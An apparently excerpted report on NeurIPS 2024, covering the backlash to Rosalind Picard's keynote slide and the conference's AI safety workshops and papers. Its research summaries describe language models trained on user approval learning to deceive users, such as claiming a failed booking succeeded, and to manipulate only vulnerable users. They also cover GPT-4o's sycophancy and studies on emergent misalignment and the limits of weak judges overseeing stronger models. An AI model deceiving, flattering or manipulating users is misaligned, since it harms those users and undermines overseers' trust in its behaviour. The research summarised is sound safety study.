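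On 16 December, MIT's Graduate Student Union and its Chinese Students and Scholars Association published an open letter asking Picard to revise her apology. They wrote that the apology "falls short of fully acknowledging the negative impacts" on the academic community and on how people see the Chinese. They also called on MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, to affirm the institute's support for its Chinese members and to recognise the harm. The Tech reported that the letter gathered 1,166 signatures. Its tone was fairly mild, and AsAmNews noted that the union had thanked Picard for her first statement.

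The letter's complaint was reasonable. Picard had treated the nationality in her first apology as an incidental detail that upset people. The signatories were concerned about how such a detail affects the people it describes, who have to work with colleagues and supervisors who heard it.

Picard addressed this concern in a further statement on 18 December, this time writing directly about Chinese and Chinese American students and colleagues. She said they "frequently contend with deliberate ethnic stereotyping that feeds an atmosphere of mistrust", which in recent years had led to "outright discrimination and abuse". She said she had spoken with students and faculty of Chinese descent at MIT who had suffered prejudice, and was arranging to meet others. She had also learned secondhand that Chinese researchers had made most of the AI submissions. She wrote of "the depth of the damage I did"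 and apologised to those who were hurting because of her actions.

The Tech reported that in this statement Picard acknowledged that her example was stereotyping, which goes slightly beyond what she said. She described stereotyping as something her colleagues face, called it "deliberate", and said that she had caused them "additional pain". It is fair to conclude that she saw her example as adding to the problem, but she never called it a stereotype, though the organisers had. In the three statements, she also never mentioned the note about honest Chinese people or her answer to the attendee, both of which her critics had objected to.

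### Was the criticism fair?

The attendee's question already contained the main argument against the slide. If a speaker tells a series of stories and mentions a nationality only in the one about cheating, the audience hears only something bad about people of that nationality. This is so even if the story is true and the speaker has no prejudice. One student's excuse is almost no evidence about a country of 1.4 billion people, so mentioning the nationality told listeners nothing useful.

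The note was meant to prevent the generalisation, but critics thought it did the opposite. Most members of any large group are honest, so there is little reason to say so unless someone might doubt it. A speaker who quoted a Canadian student would be unlikely to add that most Canadians she knew were honest. By offering the reassurance, Picard treated Chinese people's honesty as open to doubt, and the words "who I know" limited the reassurance to her acquaintances. ChatGPT's response to Beel included a similar criticism, that the note drew extra attention to the link between misconduct and nationality.

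More charitably, Picard probably foresaw that some listeners might draw a false conclusion and tried to prevent it. This fits her insistence that she never intended harm, and CSPaper, though critical, counted her among "well-meaning researchers". If so, she had noticed the risk before the talk and could have removed it by deleting one word. In her apology to the conference, however, she regretted not having recognised the potential impact beforehand. Both can be true if she expected a faulty inference but did not expect Chinese listeners to find the reassurance itself insulting.

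Few people seem to have defended the slide in public. Beel came closest, but he put questions to ChatGPT instead of arguing a case. He asked whether it wasn't true that Chinese students plagiarise more often than Western ones and that journals retract more papers by Chinese scholars. ChatGPT replied that some studies had found higher retraction rates, but attributed them largely to pressure to publish and to paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers.

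Even if that is right, it does little to justify the slide. The student blamed a lack of moral teaching, but pressure to publish and paper mills create incentives to cheat that someone with a sound moral education can still give in to. A national retraction rate also can't show why one student cheated.

Beel then asked ChatGPT whether "racist" was the right word. It answered that "xenophobic and culturally insensitive" was a better description, because the slide did not claim that one race was inferior to another. The distinction is sensible, but ChatGPT's answer carries little weight as an independent opinion because chatbots tend to repeat common views and follow the lead of the person asking. A commenter wondered whether its answers would have changed if the slide had named another nationality, and Beel agreed that this would be interesting to test.

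Some people wanted more than an apology. An online petition, *Investigate MIT Media Lab Professor Rosalind Picard for Racist Remarks*, called her comments "openly racist" and asked MIT to investigate her remarks and her professional behaviour there. Its counter has reached 11,856, about ten times the number of signatures on the open letter. The petition said that she "doubled down" when challenged, and that this raised the question of whether bias affected her teaching and her treatment of students.

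"Openly racist" is hard to reconcile with a slide on which Picard wrote that most Chinese people she knew were honest, although she did defend the example on stage instead of withdrawing it. The petition suggests a broader pattern but cites no other incident, and an improvised answer to an unexpected question is weak evidence of how someone treats her students. The open letter made the better case because its request that she and MIT acknowledge a harm did not depend on proving anything about her character.

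### What MIT and NeurIPS did next

MIT's administration had issued no statement on the remarks by 9 January 2025, according to The Tech, and does not appear to have issued one since. The union had updated its letter after Picard's apologies and again urged MIT to speak. Picard's statements appeared on the Media Lab's website, but under her name alone. Her 18 December statement met much of what the letter had asked of her personally, but it could not provide the commitment the letter had also requested from MIT, which employs both her and many of the signatories.

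NeurIPS promised to communicate its Code of Conduct clearly to invited speakers and to discuss further changes. The organisers gave no timetable. Such briefings are usually private, so outsiders can't easily tell what later speakers were told.

CSPaper proposed going further, with a light review of keynote slides or abstracts, or an advisory group on diversity. It argued that reviewers check the wording of submitted papers, while invited speakers are usually trusted on their reputation, even though a keynote reaches many more people. Reviewing Picard's abstract would not have helped, because it mentioned no student. Reviewing her slides might have, and it would take little work with so few invited talks. But speakers often change their slides up to the last minute, and some would resent needing approval for them.

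Having a second person review the slide would probably have helped more than a briefing. Picard presumably knew that NeurIPS opposes discrimination, and she seems to have believed that her note had dealt with the problem. A reviewer could have asked the attendee's question before thousands of people saw the slide.

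## Safety workshops, papers and side events

Most of the AI safety work at NeurIPS 2024 took place at the weekend workshops on 14 and 15 December, after Sutskever's and Picard's talks. Of the 56 workshops listed by NeurIPS (2024), five were mainly about safety or alignment, judging by their titles and descriptions. Saturday's were Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) and Pluralistic Alignment, which dealt with conflicts between people's values. Sunday's were Safe Generative AI, Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, and Red Teaming GenAI, which covered how to find a model's dangerous failures before release. All three Sunday workshops began at 9 a.m. and ran until at least 5 p.m., so nobody could attend more than one in full.

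### Three of the workshops

SoLaR tried to bring together AI safety researchers, who mostly study the harm that more capable systems might do, and fairness researchers, who mostly study harm that existing systems already do, such as discrimination. The two groups often work apart. The programme, NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), lists five invited speakers. Been Kim of Google DeepMind studies how to interpret models, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon chaired the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Rida Qadri works on AI and culture, Peter Henderson on AI and law, and Hannah Rose Kirk on human feedback. The posters were also varied, with topics including gender bias in AI-written interview answers, sharing the benefits of AI globally, and whether an AI could be a person.

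The NeurIPS workshop's organisers limited papers to five pages, gave each at least two reviewers, and set up a separate track for philosophy, law and policy with its own reviewers.

SoLaR also held a one-hour panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable and more general language models. The organisers called the question timely because several leading AI companies had made such models their explicit goal. The day before, Sutskever had told the conference that the field was headed towards superintelligence. The programme does not list the panellists, and no written account of their arguments has been found.

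The morning at Safe Generative AI had four 40-minute slots. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and by then one of the best-known voices on AI risk, gave the opening remarks, followed by talks from Max Tegmark of MIT, Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The organisers wrote in NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* that no workshop had focused on the topic in the past two years, which was an overstatement because SoLaR was already in its second year.

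The Safe Generative AI Workshop's website opened with the worry that AI systems smarter than people could put society at risk. The key concerns it listed were much more ordinary: biased or harmful content, privacy, attacks on models, and models that are overconfident or fail in unfamiliar situations. The nine short afternoon talks were closer to this list than to the opening worry, and most were about filtering harmful text or making models refuse bad requests.

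*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, by Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), describes training models so that their internal activity when reasoning about themselves resembles their activity when reasoning about others. In a test scenario meant to elicit deception, this training cut a 7-billion-parameter model's share of deceptive answers from 74% to 17%. It is much less certain that the training would reduce deception in situations unlike the test.

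The workshop *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* dealt with language models that had been given tools, memory and the ability to plan. Its organisers wanted to turn concerns about these systems into concrete research agendas, including concerns about what happens when many agents interact. Piatti, Jin and colleagues, who were among the presenters, had studied such interactions in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one simulation, five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles. They can take 10 tons each and the lake will refill, but if they take 15 each, only 50 tons will be there the next month, too little for the same catch. Most of the models tested overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs.

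### PRISM and the choice of raters

Companies train models on human feedback, but outsiders usually know little about the people who give it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which won the best-paper award in the datasets track, recorded who gave each rating. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through an online platform, including samples meant to match the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations each, 8,011 in total, some on any subject they liked and some about values or controversial topics. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant scored every answer from 1 to 100 without knowing which model had written it, then continued the conversation with their favourite.

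People raised different subjects and liked different models, so the ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. The researchers also simulated a developer who gives everyone the model that a sample of people likes best. People whose group was missing from the sample could get a model that suited them less.

Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 raters give answer A a score of 80 and answer B a score of 60, while the other 30 give A only 20 and B 80. B wins with an average of 66 to A's 62. If the developer instead recruits 90 raters of the first kind and 10 of the second, A wins by 74 to 62, although each kind of rater gives the same scores as before. A would also win in the first group, by 70 to 30, if the raters simply voted, because votes don't record how strongly the minority dislikes A. PRISM's scores do record this.

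PRISM shows that the choice of raters affects the result, but it doesn't establish which raters a company should choose, which is as much a political question as a technical one. The dataset is also less global than "75 countries" suggests, since the conversations were mainly in English and many participants lived in Britain or the United States.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, in several languages, and found that people's preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. Recruiting better raters would not solve this problem, because raters can't express a preference for something different if all the answers on offer are alike. The researchers therefore prompted models to produce deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons this way. Their work supports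 PRISM's main finding and has overtaken PRISM as a source of training data in languages other than English.

### What happens when users' approval is the goal

*Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), examines what a model learns when its raters are its own users. The paper was a spotlight at SoLaR. Tan (2024) reported in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* that Carroll had already presented it in October at an alignment workshop in California.

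The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, to get approval from simulated users. The settings included therapy-style conversations, advice on personal decisions, and travel booking. The models reliably learned to game the feedback. For example, a model could earn a better rating by telling the user that a failed booking had succeeded.

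The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users and manipulate only them. Because it could tell the two kinds of user apart, it could treat each in whatever way earned the best ratings. A company checking a random sample of 100 conversations would see, on average, only two with vulnerable users. Further safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler.

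All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which manipulation would be rewarded. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens among real people.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The episode confirmed that training on users' approval can go wrong in a real product, but not the more worrying result about targeting, since GPT-4o seems to have flattered people quite generally.

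### How deep alignment training goes

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a SoLaR poster, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether good behaviour lasts once a model has learned it. They argued that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training.

Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a way of compressing data. A model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Pre-training uses an enormous dataset, D₁, and alignment training a tiny one, D₂. When new data arrives and the model has to give something up, sacrificing its fit to the small dataset costs least overall. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers derived that the fit to D₂ changes faster than the fit to D₁ by a factor that grows in proportion to

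k = |D₁| / |D₂|

where the bars stand for the size of each dataset. With a trillion tokens of pre-training data and ten million of alignment data, for example, k would be 100,000.

In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at several stages of its training. Training a later copy to behave like an earlier one was easier than the reverse. In another experiment, they trained models on good examples and then on a small number of bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples lost their good behaviour faster at first, but then the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data.

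The experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the good behaviour was fairly simple, such as writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers. The word "resist" in the title is a little misleading, since nothing in the experiments suggests that the models were trying to preserve anything.

The paper won a best-paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, but other results complicate its account. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This supports Ji and colleagues' claim that a little training can undo alignment. But a return to what the model learned in pre-training does not easily explain the malicious answers, because ordinary web text is not consistently malicious. Wang, Dupré la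 Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then found, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to repair such a model, so alignment can also be restored quickly. Both findings are reasons to test a model again after any further training, however small.

### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

Human feedback works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI that knows more than its supervisors. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind compared several such methods in a main-track paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

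In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In consultancy, the judge questions a single strong model, which has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. As a baseline, the judge answers alone. The researchers tested these methods on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, using about 5 million model calls. Weaker language models stood in for human judges.

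Debate beat consultancy on every task, as one would hope, because a judge who hears only a dishonest adviser has nobody to point out the errors. Debate also beat the judge's unaided answers when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, since they could quote the relevant passages. Results were mixed on mathematics and other tasks where the debaters and the judge had the same information. Those tasks are more relevant to superintelligence, because a supervisor may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

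The result made an earlier one look less general. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, but only on questions about a story the judges had not read. Kenton and colleagues did not train any model to debate, which limits their result too. Training might make debaters better at exposing mistakes or at misleading the judge.

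In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows, rating models on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would expect to win about ten games out of eleven, the weaker overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in three other oversight games. Even in debate, the overseer failed too often to be relied on alone.

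### Benchmarks that measure something else

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track. The researchers suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, which would let a company present gains in capability as progress on safety.

To test this, they collected the scores of dozens of models on standard capability tests and combined them into one number per model, a weighted average that captured about three-quarters of the variation. They then ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

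ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and similar for a test of moral judgement. It was strongly negative for a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, because more capable models know more. Bias and some measures of overconfidence were only weakly correlated with capability.

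A benchmark can still be useful despite a high correlation, because some kinds of safety may really improve as models get better. But if a problem shrinks anyway as companies build more capable models, safety researchers can do more good by working on other problems, which was the paper's main recommendation. The correlations describe the models of 2024, and new training methods could change them.

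Some of the same researchers followed their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many poorly defined what they were supposed to measure and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Both papers support the criticism in *Safetywashing*, and the review shows that it applies well beyond safety.

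### Socials and side events

None of the eight official evening socials listed by NeurIPS was devoted to AI safety, but two touched on it. A social about space research included a team challenge on trust, safety and ethics, and one on faith discussed how to align AI with human values.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, invited people interested in AI safety to a side event at The Kent, a venue in central Vancouver. The event page lists 36 people as going. Transluce, a new non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems, held a Thursday lunch near the convention centre with short talks and a demonstration.

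Local groups held plenty of events, but these were about AI in general. AI Network of BC (2024) held a networking reception on 9 December, and Simon Fraser University (SFU, 2024) ran three mornings of research talks. Vancouver AI (2024) organised a meetup at a space museum on 14 December, with ethics among many advertised topics. UBC AI Safety, a group at the University of British Columbia, had drawn 60 people to a social in October but does not appear to have held one during the conference.

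The week also lacked a large meeting for alignment researchers. FAR.AI, a non-profit that runs a series of alignment workshops, had gathered 160 people in Santa Cruz in October. A year later it held its workshop in San Diego on the two days just before NeurIPS, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025). The official programme changed too, with socials that included a panel on the safety of agents, organised jointly by the Center for AI Safety and the British institute (NeurIPS, 2025).

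### How much of the programme was about safety?

The five workshops on safety or alignment made up 9% of the 56. Another eight covered related subjects, such as fairness, regulation, interpretability and attacks on models, and including them brings the total to 13, or 23%. Others could classify the workshops differently, particularly those on interpretability, which many safety researchers regard as central to their work. Competition for places also affected the figure, as Salim and colleagues turned down strong proposals on language models to balance the topics.

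Safety had a smaller share of the refereed papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort every paper accepted at NeurIPS and two similar conferences, ICML and ICLR, by title and abstract. The model classed 370 of the 8,905 papers from 2024 as safety research, or 4.2%, up from 1.5% a year earlier. The share was similar at all three conferences, which suggests that about 170 of the roughly 4,000 papers in the NeurIPS main track were about safety. The combined share rose to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't include that year's NeurIPS.

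These numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety research. Boris the Brave (2025), in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, put safety at perhaps half a dozen posters in the main programme, or 0.1%, about a sixtieth of the classifier's share for that year. This was one visitor's impression, and he seems to have defined safety more narrowly. The classifier included a lot of research on interpretability and robustness, which an attendee might not recognise as safety work. In eight years of papers, it found 657 on interpretability but only nine on control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. It also classified papers by the claims in their abstracts, so it would have counted the kind of benchmark that *Safetywashing* criticised.

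Safety was a small but growing part of the refereed programme in Vancouver, and its share of the workshops was about twice as large. It had less presence on the main stage, where none of the seven invited talks was mainly about AI safety, although Picard came close when she asked what to optimise. In 2025 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote on how AI could break society. Boris the Brave thought the talk was well pitched to its audience.
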